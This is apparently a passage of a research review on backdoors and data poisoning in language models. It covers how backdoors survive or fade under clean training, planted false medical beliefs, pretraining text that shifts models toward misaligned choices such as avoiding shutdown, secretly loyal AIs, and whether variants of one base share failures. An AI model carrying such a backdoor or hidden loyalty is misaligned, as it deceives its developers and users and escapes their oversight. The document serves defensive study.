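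Reinforcement learning can reach behaviour that nobody wrote down, but only if the model produces it during training. In its basic form, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $A$ is positive for attempts that score better than average and negative for those that score worse. If the trigger never appears, the model hardly ever produces the target behaviour, and there is nothing to penalize. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model made about 19,200 attempts during this stage. At each token the researchers also excluded the unlikeliest options, which together held about 5% of the probability, so the agent had even less chance of stumbling on a rare malicious command.

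As in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, an attempt that did leak data would not necessarily have scored worse, because the reward depended only on whether the agent fixed the software and, if it didn't, on how closely its change resembled the correct one.

A simpler reason why reinforcement learning didn't remove these backdoors is that its updates were small. Its learning rate was at most one-hundredth of the rate in SFT, and it ran for one-twentieth as many updates. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough ceiling on how far the parameters could move, and this ceiling was about 2,000 times lower than for SFT. The experiment is good evidence about light reinforcement learning, but a company that trains for much longer could get a different result.

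Training that directly opposes the target behaviour works differently. Suppose a developer somehow includes triggered inputs with normal responses. Raising the probability of the normal response has to take probability from something else, and the target behaviour has most of it. In the single-token case, where the clean loss is $-\log(1-p)$, the product of the two gradients with respect to the logit is

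$$-(1-p) \times p,$$

which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The pressure is also strongest when the backdoor works about half the time, and it doesn't depend on a lucky overlap between two tasks.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still train the model against the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a language-switching backdoor this way, using 50 to 100 corrective examples. This approach relies on the model using some of the same internal mechanisms with and without the trigger, which it may not do for every behaviour.

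One result counts against the idea that clean preference training does little to weaken a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used a reward model trained on human preferences, then brought the attack success rate close to zero in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Clean DPO also brought it close to zero, in separate runs with only 0.5% of the refusal examples poisoned.

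The DPO result is not very surprising, because preference data about harmful requests would often have opposed this behaviour. The PPO result is harder to explain, because the poisoned models already refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger before PPO began, so the target behaviour should rarely have come up in training. But the trigger was an ordinary English sentence, and people in the preference data may have written similar ones. *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, found that a similar method, reinforcement learning against a preference model, left a code backdoor active.

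### Backdoors that faded and backdoors that lasted

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared four kinds of backdoor under the same clean training. They planted each one in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For three of the four, the target behaviour was a fixed refusal to answer. The researchers then trained the models on clean film reviews, as a cautious developer might, and afterwards on mathematics and programming. These are the ASRs for the two larger models:

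| Kind of backdoor | Model | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of rare tokens | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger of rare tokens | Llama, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | Llama, 1 billion | 100% | 77% | 29% |
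| Direct edit of the weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Direct edit of the weights | Llama, 1 billion | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger designed to last | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger designed to last | Llama, 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of these backdoors had a 100% ASR in the Qwen model at release. Training on clean reviews reduced one to 4% and left the other at 100%, so the ASR at release is a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. The backdoors in the edited models may be less durable than they look, because Cui and colleagues kept that method's original set-up and give no ASR for unpoisoned models. If the target was one of the two review labels, a model with no backdoor would have produced it about half the time.

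Cui and colleagues also measured how well the backdoor and clean gradients agreed before clean training. In a comparison that appears to use the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.60 for the trigger designed to last, which kept its ASR of 100% after training on clean reviews. For the rare-token trigger, the similarity was 0.20, and the ASR fell from 100% to 70%. The first-order equation correctly predicts that the trigger with the higher similarity lasts better, but it also predicts that clean training strengthens the backdoor whenever the similarity is positive, and the rare-token backdoor weakened. This may be because the researchers took the gradients with respect to the model's final-layer vectors, not its parameters, or because they measured the agreement only once and it could have changed during training.

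Developers often want a model to keep its old skills while it learns new ones, and the methods they use for this can protect a backdoor as well. Cui and colleagues compared three ways of teaching mathematics and programming to the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the longest-lasting backdoor:

| Method | ASR | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update all weights on the new tasks | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
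| Same, with clean film reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Hold some of the weights fixed | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Mixing in old examples preserves the model's ability to classify reviews, which this backdoor seems to depend on. Holding weights fixed preserves whatever they contain, including any backdoor, and here it also kept the model from learning to program. Training on the new tasks without either method weakened the backdoor most, but it made the model worse at its original task.

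Preserving old skills did not preserve every backdoor. The rare-token backdoor in the Qwen model stayed at 0% in the last column of the earlier table, which also comes from training with clean reviews mixed in. The danger is greatest when a backdoor and a useful skill rely on the same parts of the model, because protecting the skill then also protects the backdoor. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and sorting film reviews is far simpler than the work of an agent.

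### Slow decay under clean pretraining

Continued pretraining is the mildest form of clean training, since it teaches the model nothing about how to respond to requests. Souly and colleagues followed one backdoor through the last thousand or so updates of Pythia's original pretraining schedule and found that its ASR fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean updates:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) \approx a - b \log t.$$

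On such a curve, each tenfold increase in training removes about the same amount. In an invented example, a backdoor that loses 15 percentage points between updates 10 and 100 loses another 15 by update 1,000, and needs 9,000 more updates to lose the next 15. The fast early drop might therefore make clean training look more promising than it is. The curve can't keep this shape forever, because it would eventually fall below zero, but a thousand updates are too few to show where its shape changes.

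The learning rate was also at its lowest in this part of the schedule. According to the first-order equation, a smaller $\eta$ means each update changes the backdoor less, so the same amount of clean text might have weakened it more earlier in pretraining.

Clean pretraining weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise. Poisoning had made the model switch to German after some strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining soon corrected most of these mistakes, while the real trigger still worked some of the time. A tester would then have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

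A longer run of clean fine-tuning removed a different backdoor almost completely. In some of their Llama fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start and followed it with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When they spread the poison through a similar amount of clean data instead, the backdoor survived. The order matters because continued exposure to poison renews the backdoor. An outsider's documents are also scattered through pretraining, but the renewal stops when pretraining ends because all the later training data is clean.

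### Suppressed or removed

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero can mean that the model no longer connects the trigger with the target behaviour, or that it still does but training has made another response more likely. In the second case, the backdoor is only suppressed, and further training could bring it back.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes clean preference training as deactivating a backdoor without eliminating it. Its evidence is that poisoning SFT and then preference training produced a much stronger backdoor than poisoning either alone. For instance, PPO with a poisoned reward model had almost no effect on its own, but it made the backdoor work in the larger models when the SFT data had also been poisoned.

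This result shows that the two attacks strengthen each other, but not that clean training leaves a backdoor behind. In those runs, the poisoned preference training came directly after the poisoned SFT, with no clean training in between to deactivate the backdoor. A three-stage experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comes closer to testing that, because it put clean DPO between the poisoned SFT and the poisoned PPO. The poisoned PPO did not revive the backdoor. At least in this case, clean DPO seems to have removed most of what the later attack could have used.

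Backdoors that return during clean training are better evidence of suppression, because new poison can't explain their return. The clearest case is the backdoor in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* that came back after pirate training. The easily learned trigger in Cui and colleagues' Qwen model may be another, since its attack success rate rose from 4% to 17% during the second round of clean training. However, that rise comes from a single run, and the same backdoor kept fading in the Llama model.

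Both outcomes seem possible, and the attack success rate alone can't distinguish them. Researchers who know the trigger could measure the backdoor loss and compare it with that of a model that never had the backdoor. They could also train both models on the same few poisoned examples and see which learns the behaviour faster. If the cleaned model learned it much faster, clean training would have only suppressed the backdoor.

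## Poisoned beliefs and dispositions that need no trigger

Planted text can also change how a model answers ordinary questions, without a trigger. If someone fills part of a corpus with a false claim, the base model may repeat it to anyone who asks. Text about AI systems that behave badly may make a model more likely to behave badly itself. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, altered beliefs of this kind lasted through SFT and DPO.

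The attack success rate (ASR) counts triggered inputs, so it doesn't apply here. The natural measure is how much more often the poisoned model shows some behaviour $b$ than a clean model does on ordinary inputs $x$ about the subject:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p_{\text{poisoned}}(b \mid x) - p_{\text{clean}}(b \mid x)\,\big].$$

For a well-hidden backdoor this is close to zero. The second term causes a practical problem. An investigator who knows a backdoor's trigger can compare the model's behavior with and without it. But measuring a planted belief properly requires a second model that was never trained on the poison, and a developer who downloaded a finished base model rarely has one.

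### Reach, visibility and correction

A planted belief can affect everyone who brings up the subject, in every product built on the base model, without further effort from the attacker. Small shifts therefore add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that a subject comes up in one conversation in 1,000 and the poison makes a false answer two percentage points more likely. That is 20 extra false answers per million conversations. A backdoor that works 90% of the time, but whose trigger appears once in ten million conversations, would affect only 0.09 per million. However, the attacker who plants a belief can't choose who gets the false answer or when.

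In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, even a small amount of misinformation can produce models that endanger patients. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team did the work, told NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that language models rely heavily on unverified training data. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that models often back up false health claims with scientific-sounding explanations, which make the claims more believable.

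Patients and doctors mostly use post-trained models, so the danger to them depends on whether the false claims remain after post-training. Zhang and colleagues' results on products and general facts make it plausible that the claims do remain.

How easily a developer would notice such poisoning is debatable. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call systematic political bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. This works only for topics that evaluators think to ask about. They could miss a false claim about how two drugs interact, since the model may be accurate on everything else. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* argues for checks beyond conventional benchmarks, such as comparing a model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database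 of established medical facts and the relations between them.

Small shifts also take many questions to detect. By a common rule of thumb, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of noticing a difference $d$ between two error rates that average $p$ needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

questions for each model. If poison raised the share of false answers from 2% to 4%, this would be nearly 1,200 questions on that one subject.

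Once a developer knows about a planted belief, it should be easier to correct than a backdoor, because the developer can train on ordinary questions with correct answers and doesn't need to find a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne are less optimistic about bias. They point out that developers can't easily trace it to particular documents among trillions of tokens, that RLHF can suppress the obvious cases while subtle ones remain, and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A false claim about a drug dose, which has a correct answer to train on, should therefore be easier to fix than a political slant, which may affect thousands of judgements that have no correct answer.

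### Text about how AI systems behave

Planting a disposition deliberately is harder than planting a fact, or at least less predictable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave. They added text as an attacker would, though they weren't simulating an attack, and measured how much of the effect remained after post-training.

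The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of selected material. One version used this corpus unchanged. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents from the corpus. Two more versions received about 5.5 billion extra tokens of machine-written text, roughly 1% of the total, about AI systems facing a high-stakes decision. The systems chose badly in one version's text and well in the other's. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and fiction.

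To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect spread.

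They also trained versions that received only 500 million tokens of the extra text, either during the 50-billion-token stage or in one more billion tokens at the very end. All versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and about 260,000 response pairs for DPO. These are the shares of misaligned choices on the 2,671 scenarios, with prompts that told the model it was an AI:

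| Change to the training text | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour, at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour, in the 50-billion-token stage | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour, at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

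Text about good behaviour had the most lasting effect. Spread throughout training, it lowered the base model's score by 35.5 points compared with the unchanged corpus, and about 80% of that difference (28.6 points) remained after post-training. Text about bad behaviour at the very end raised the score by 28.8 points, of which only 6.5 remained. Without a system prompt, the remaining difference was 10.8 points. Post-training seems to have moved both extremes towards the middle, and moved the bad one further.

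When Tice and colleagues spread the text about bad behaviour throughout training, the finished model made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on the unchanged corpus. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. This is a guess, and the same model had already behaved oddly before post-training, when its score fell early in the 50-billion-token stage although the share of bad text had not changed. Until someone can explain this, an attacker could not rely on planted text to push a model in the intended direction.

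The threat depends a good deal on when the model sees the planted text during training. An outsider's documents land at random positions, which most resembles the version that backfired. An insider or a supplier of weights could add text at the end, where it had far more influence on the base model. The 500 million tokens added there were about 0.09% of the model's training data but half of its last billion tokens.

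The late text also affected the scenarios without matching documents. In these scenarios, bad text at the very end raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 67.9%. After post-training, the difference was 4 to 10 points, depending on the system prompt.

Differences may have remained partly because the safety data in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with deception or power-seeking. As with backdoors, a developer might close more of the gap by training directly against these choices.

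Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 1.86 million harmless conversations, a mix of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. In this single test, with one kind of data, the scores stayed close to where post-training had left them. The remaining differences between versions lasted, but the high scores of the poisoned base models didn't come back, unlike the backdoor that returned after pirate training.

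Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning. After post-training, the model trained with bad text at the very end averaged 0.49 on seven capability benchmarks, the same as the model trained on the unchanged corpus.

The scores are limited evidence, since the models chose between two printed options and took no actions. Guessing would score 50%, so the 44.7% for the unchanged corpus may reflect confusion as much as inclination. The falls to 9% and below and the rises to 67% and above are better evidence that the text had an effect. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so their error estimates cover rewordings of the prompt but not differences between training runs.

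### Preparing a model for a second poisoning

Some researchers worry most about a disposition called secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a particular party, its principal, while concealing this from the developer and other legitimate parties. The essay classifies these loyalties by the range of situations in which they appear and by how fully the attacker must specify the model's actions in advance. A simple backdoor is narrow in both respects, with one trigger and one planned response. A broad loyalty would influence many decisions the attacker never foresaw. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes the worst case, in which advanced AI systems with a planted loyalty help someone seize power.

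Poisoned pretraining data alone seems a poor way to create such a loyalty. Pretraining teaches a model facts and patterns, and a model can describe how a devoted agent behaves without behaving like one. But the poison could still prepare the model for a later attack. According to an argument from February 2026, if the base model has already been trained on a lot of text about the principal, its interests and the way loyal agents serve it, an attacker who later gets into the post-training data doesn't have to teach any of this. A few examples that connect the assistant to what the model has already learned might be enough, and because they need to spell out less, a filter or a human reader would be less likely to notice them. On this view, the pretraining poison doesn't have to change behaviour, so it may also need less text, and less suspicious text, than a backdoor does.

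The preparation may be unnecessary. A reader commenting on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* pointed out that language models already know a lot about even obscure organizations, including what those organizations would want done on their behalf. If so, poisoned documents would add little for any well-known principal, though they might still help with an invented one or supply detailed examples of how a loyal assistant acts.

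The evidence on whether knowledge can turn into disposition is more mixed than the sceptical argument assumes. The extra documents in *Alignment Pretraining* only described what AI systems did, yet they changed what the models chose when addressed as an AI, which is some evidence that descriptions of a role can affect how a model plays it. But when Tice and colleagues used stories about admirable AI characters instead, the effect was much weaker than with documents about specific high-stakes decisions. A general picture of a good or loyal agent may therefore not be enough, at least for a model of that size. Picking the misaligned option in a written scenario is also very different from working covertly for one party across many situations.

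Banerjee and Aarne are similarly cautious in *AI Integrity* (June 2026). They consider secret loyalty the most severe long-term threat, and judged that the models of that time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf but might soon acquire them. They say it is unclear whether pretraining poison can produce a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes to behaviour than such an indirect method allows. They do think it can plant simple backdoors, and cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Confirming that the planted text was responsible would require comparing R1 with a model trained without it.

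They also think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than pretraining data, expecting attacks to come through the public web and perhaps underestimating insiders. The preparation argument relies on roughly the opposite assumption, that nobody can inspect a web-sized corpus document by document. Both could be true, since a company might run elaborate automatic filters on its web data but read almost none of it, while its staff read some of the post-training examples but trust their source. If post-training data is poorly guarded, an insider gains little from preparing the base model first.

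In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They used fine-tuning, so their work doesn't show whether poisoning the pretraining data could produce such a loyalty or prepare a model for one.

### Whether poisons at two stages combine

The preparation argument predicts that poison at an early stage reduces the amount an attacker needs later. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested this for two stages of post-training, using a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, after SFT and then DPO:

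| Share of refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Share of preference pairs poisoned in DPO | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples, which is about 23 of 4,500, had no visible effect by itself but halved the share of preference pairs that the attacker needed for a perfect result. More early poison could not make up for too little late poison, as the last row shows. (The study treats 0.5% plus 1% as the same budget as 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples isn't the same.)

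This supports the general idea that an apparently harmless early poison can make a later one easier. But the resemblance to a secret loyalty is limited, because both stages taught the same behaviour with the same trigger, so the second poison reinforced something the model had already practised. The preparation argument depends on the model learning facts in one stage and a disposition in another, without a trigger. The study leaves combining pretraining and post-training poison to future work.

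When the two poisons used different triggers, as they might if two attackers acted independently, the researchers saw no sign that the poisons strengthened each other. They used a reward model to score an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to harmful requests, with lower scores meaning more harmful responses. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers present, scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone. An early poison may therefore help only if the later one builds on it, which would require one attacker to poison both stages or two attackers to coordinate.

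The study's three-stage experiment suggested that clean training between the stages is another obstacle, and a base model normally goes through a lot of clean SFT. An attacker who poisons the SFT data would avoid most of this intervening training.

*Alignment Pretraining* also tests the role of pretraining more directly, by fine-tuning its four main models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. This narrow training led to broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions, as it had in other models. None of the four pretraining corpora made a consistent difference. If text about badly behaved AI systems prepares a model for later poisoning, one might have expected the model pretrained on 5.5 billion tokens of it to fare worst.

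This is evidence against a simple version of the argument. But the argument is about how little poison would be needed later, and the harmful datasets may have been large enough to corrupt any of the models. To test the argument, researchers would have to give a prepared and an unprepared copy of the same base several small doses of the same post-training poison, and see whether the prepared copy needs less. They would also have to check whether the smaller dose is harder for a filter to catch.

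### Safety classifiers built from the same base

Developers often screen a model's inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, a second model that flags harmful content. Some build the classifier by fine-tuning the same base model as the product, so a false belief planted in that base could affect both. For example, if the base has learned that a dangerous drug combination is safe, the product might recommend it and the classifier might fail to flag the recommendation. Pretraining poison that makes the product easier to corrupt later could also make the classifier easier to corrupt.

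This concern is untested. Kurita, Michel and Neubig compromised text classifiers by poisoning pretrained weights, but their attack needed a trigger and the models were much older. Fine-tuning a classifier on thousands of labelled examples might correct a planted belief, or the examples might not cover the subject at all. A check against a medical knowledge graph would not depend on the base model in this way, but it can only catch false claims about facts the graph contains.

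## What varied post-training does and does not protect against

Several variants of one base are a useful safeguard only if they don't all fail on the same input. The argument that they might has four steps:

1. The variants come from the same base model.
2. That base contains a backdoor.
3. Every recipe leaves the backdoor in place.
4. One trigger therefore activates all the variants.

A developer who made all the variants knows that they share a base, but a company that buys products from two suppliers may not, since either supplier could have started from someone else's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method for inferring which model descends from which, partly so that customers can audit a model after an outside vendor has fine-tuned it.

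Experiments show that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a base model, but nobody knows how often this has happened, so any claim that a particular base contains one is an assumption.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues raised the concern about inheritance in 2021, before most of these experiments. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, they introduced the term foundation model for a broadly trained model that others adapt, and warned that every adapted model inherits its defects. They compared the security role of a foundation model to that of an operating system, a single point of failure for everything built on it. In the chapter on AI safety, they added that if several critical functions or failsafes use the same foundation model, they could all fail together. But about poisoning specifically, they said only that it might affect every adapted application, and later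 evidence supports this more cautious wording.

The evidence for the third step is limited. Hu and colleagues showed that a pretraining backdoor can survive one clean pipeline, and Zhan and colleagues showed the same for a backdoor in purchased weights. Neither result covers every recipe, and at least one backdoor did not survive training on Souly and colleagues' corrective examples.

Even if every variant keeps the backdoor, the same triggered input might activate it in one and not another. The best evidence on this comes from weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 base models with a billion parameters each and post-trained two copies of each for safety, changing only the order of the examples. They then measured how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak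 prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. After correction for sampling noise, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same base and 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

So two models from one base had almost the same weaknesses, although the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both in only 67% of pairs. But these pairs differed about as little as two training runs can. Chang and colleagues found nearly the same gap when they repeated the comparison with different safety data, but the models in each pair again shared the same data. The 0.984 is therefore better read as an upper limit for varied recipes than as an estimate.

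### Five variants of one base

A simple probability model shows how much depends on the third step. Let $p$ be the probability that the base is compromised, and let $s$ be the probability that a recipe leaves the backdoor usable, meaning that the attacker can still achieve their aim with it. Suppose for now that the recipes succeed or fail independently of one another. With $N$ variants,

$$P(\text{all compromised}) = p\,s^N, \qquad P(\text{at least one compromised}) = p\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

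The first formula contains $p$ only once, however many variants there are, because there is only one base to compromise.

The correlation between two variants follows from the same assumptions. Each is compromised with probability $ps$, and both are with probability $ps^2$, so

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{ps^2 - (ps)^2}{ps(1-ps)} = \frac{s(1-p)}{1-ps}.$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $s$. So if the variants' recipes nearly always leave the backdoor in place, the variants are almost perfectly correlated, even if the base is very unlikely to be compromised.

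The table gives results for five variants and a 1% chance that the base is compromised. The 1% is invented, but every figure is proportional to it, so a 0.1% chance would make each figure a tenth as large.

| Chance that a recipe leaves the backdoor usable ($s$) | A single variant | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 1.00% | 0.99% | 0.59% |
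| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.97% | 0.50% | 0.031% |
| 0.2 | 0.20% | 0.67% | 0.058% | 0.00032% |

If $s = 0.9$, all five variants are compromised with probability 0.59%, compared with 0.90% for a single variant, so the other four add very little protection. With five independent bases, the probability would be $0.009^5$, or about 6 in 100 billion. The two joint probabilities differ by a factor of $1/p^4$, which is 100 million here regardless of $s$. A developer who multiplied the variants' individual risks together would understate the joint risk by that factor.

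With $s = 0.2$, recipes usually remove the backdoor, and the probability that all five variants are compromised is only about three in a million. However, the probability that at least one is compromised is 0.67%, more than three times the 0.2% for a single model. This matters if the developer sells all five, because an attacker may need the backdoor to work in only one of them. Adding more variants increases this risk, even though it makes it less likely that all of them are compromised.

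Nobody could check a figure like 6 in 100 billion by experiment, because a researcher would need about 17 billion sets of five bases to expect one such failure. Butler and Finelli made this point about critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that when the required failure rates are extremely low, testing can't show that separately written programs fail independently, and that the assumption is too weakly supported to take for granted. The figure for independent bases is useful for comparison, but it doesn't show whether real bases are independent.

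### Survival is not an attack success rate

The parameter $s$ is the share of post-training recipes that leave an attacker with a usable backdoor. A published attack success rate (ASR) describes one model's outputs, so using it as $s$ would be a mistake. Even a low ASR can be enough for an attacker who has many attempts.

Suppose each of the five recipes reduces the backdoor to an ASR of 7%, which is what SFT did to Zhan and colleagues' largest model. An attacker who can get 50 varied triggered inputs in front of one of these variants succeeds at least once with probability

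$$1 - (1-0.07)^{50} \approx 97\%.$$

This attacker compromises every variant, so $s$ is close to 1 and the probability that all five are compromised is close to 1%. With $s = 0.07$, that probability would have been about 2 in 100 million. The same five variants would be fairly safe against an attacker who has only one chance. Because $s$ depends on the attacker's opportunities as well as on the recipe, a developer has to decide which attacker to plan for before estimating $s$.

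### Recipes can share a blind spot

The model also assumes that one recipe's success at removing the backdoor gives no information about another's. This is doubtful, because some backdoors may be hard for any ordinary recipe to remove and others easy. If $S$ is the survival probability for a particular backdoor, and it varies from one backdoor to the next, then

$$P(\text{all compromised}) = p\,\mathbb{E}[S^N] \ge p\,(\mathbb{E}[S])^N.$$

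In the extreme case, one backdoor in five survives every recipe and the other four survive none. The average survival rate is still 0.2, but the probability that all five variants are compromised rises from 0.00032% to 0.2%, so five variants give the developer no more protection than one.

Engineers faced a similar problem with software. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the system's chance of failing is roughly proportional to the $N$-th power of a single program's failure rate. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor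 missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the published rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

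The programs failed together partly because the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications and didn't make N-version programming useless. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

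Variants of one base start out worse than these programs, which different people wrote separately, apart from a function for comparing numbers that they were all given. The programs are more like the post-training recipes. People who design recipes use many of the same public datasets and train against the same familiar harms, so they may also leave out the same unfamiliar ones. If no recipe includes examples of declining to run a stranger's script, a backdoor that makes a model run one could survive them all. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studied whether automated decision systems with shared components fail the same people, and found that sharing training data seemed to make this problem worse.

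There is little direct evidence on whether different post-training recipes remove the same backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO and clean PPO both deactivated the backdoor, but both used the same public preference data about harmlessness, so the recipes weren't very different. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, ordinary SFT and pirate-voice SFT had different outcomes in three of five cases. Backdoor survival therefore isn't perfectly correlated across recipes, and a developer who varies them enough can gain some protection.

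### Majority voting

A developer could run all the variants on each task and take the majority answer. In the table's fourth column, this helps when $s$ is 0.2, makes no difference at 0.5, and is slightly worse than using a single model at 0.9. When most recipes leave the backdoor in place, most variants in a compromised set will usually have it and can outvote the rest.

To win a vote, the compromised variants must also misbehave on the same input. Suppose all five variants have a backdoor that fires independently on 7% of triggered inputs. The chance that at least three fire on the same input is then about 0.3%. With one triggered input, an attacker would be much less likely to succeed against the vote than against a single model, but with 1,000, the attacker would still win at least one vote about 95% of the time.

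Assuming that the variants fail independently is again optimistic. Hu and colleagues' weaker backdoor fired repeatedly on some prompts and never on others, and Chang and colleagues found that models from one base have nearly the same weak prompts. If all five variants fire on the same 7% of triggered inputs, the vote fails on those inputs too and protects no better than a single variant.

Voting on free text or commands can also fail because there are many correct ways to write most shell commands, while a backdoor may produce one exact string. Hu and colleagues' best 4-billion-parameter agents matched the first token of the reference command on 67% of ordinary test tasks but matched the whole command on only 11.5%. Some of the mismatches were presumably errors, but others would have been acceptable alternatives. If two of five variants write the attacker's command and the other three write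 three different correct ones, the attacker's command is the most common answer and wins the vote. The developer can avoid this by comparing what the commands do, or by requiring more than half of the variants to agree before anything runs.

If a backdoor made models output gibberish, each compromised variant would probably write different nonsense, so no answer would win a vote among them. The system would stop working on triggered inputs, but the failure would be obvious.

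### Fallback models

What matters for a fallback model is the probability that it is compromised given that the main model is. For two variants of one base, this is

$$\frac{ps^2}{ps} = s.$$

If $s$ is 0.9, a developer who replaces a backdoored model with another variant of the same base has a 90% chance of installing the same backdoor. With an independent base, the chance would be 0.9%. The low prior probability of a compromised base no longer helps, because the first model's failure has shown that the base may be compromised.

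This reasoning applies when the failure came from the base. If it came from a bad batch of preference data, a variant trained on other data would be a good replacement. The developer often won't know the source, but can get some evidence by running the input that caused the failure several times on every variant. If they all fail, the likely source is the base or some training data they share. If only one fails, its own post-training is the more likely source, although the other variants' post-training might have removed a backdoor that they all inherited.

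The fallback can be something other than a model. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs on different processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could continue the flight and land using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on that didn't depend on either program being right. For an agent, the equivalent would be to stop and ask a person.

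### Comparing outputs

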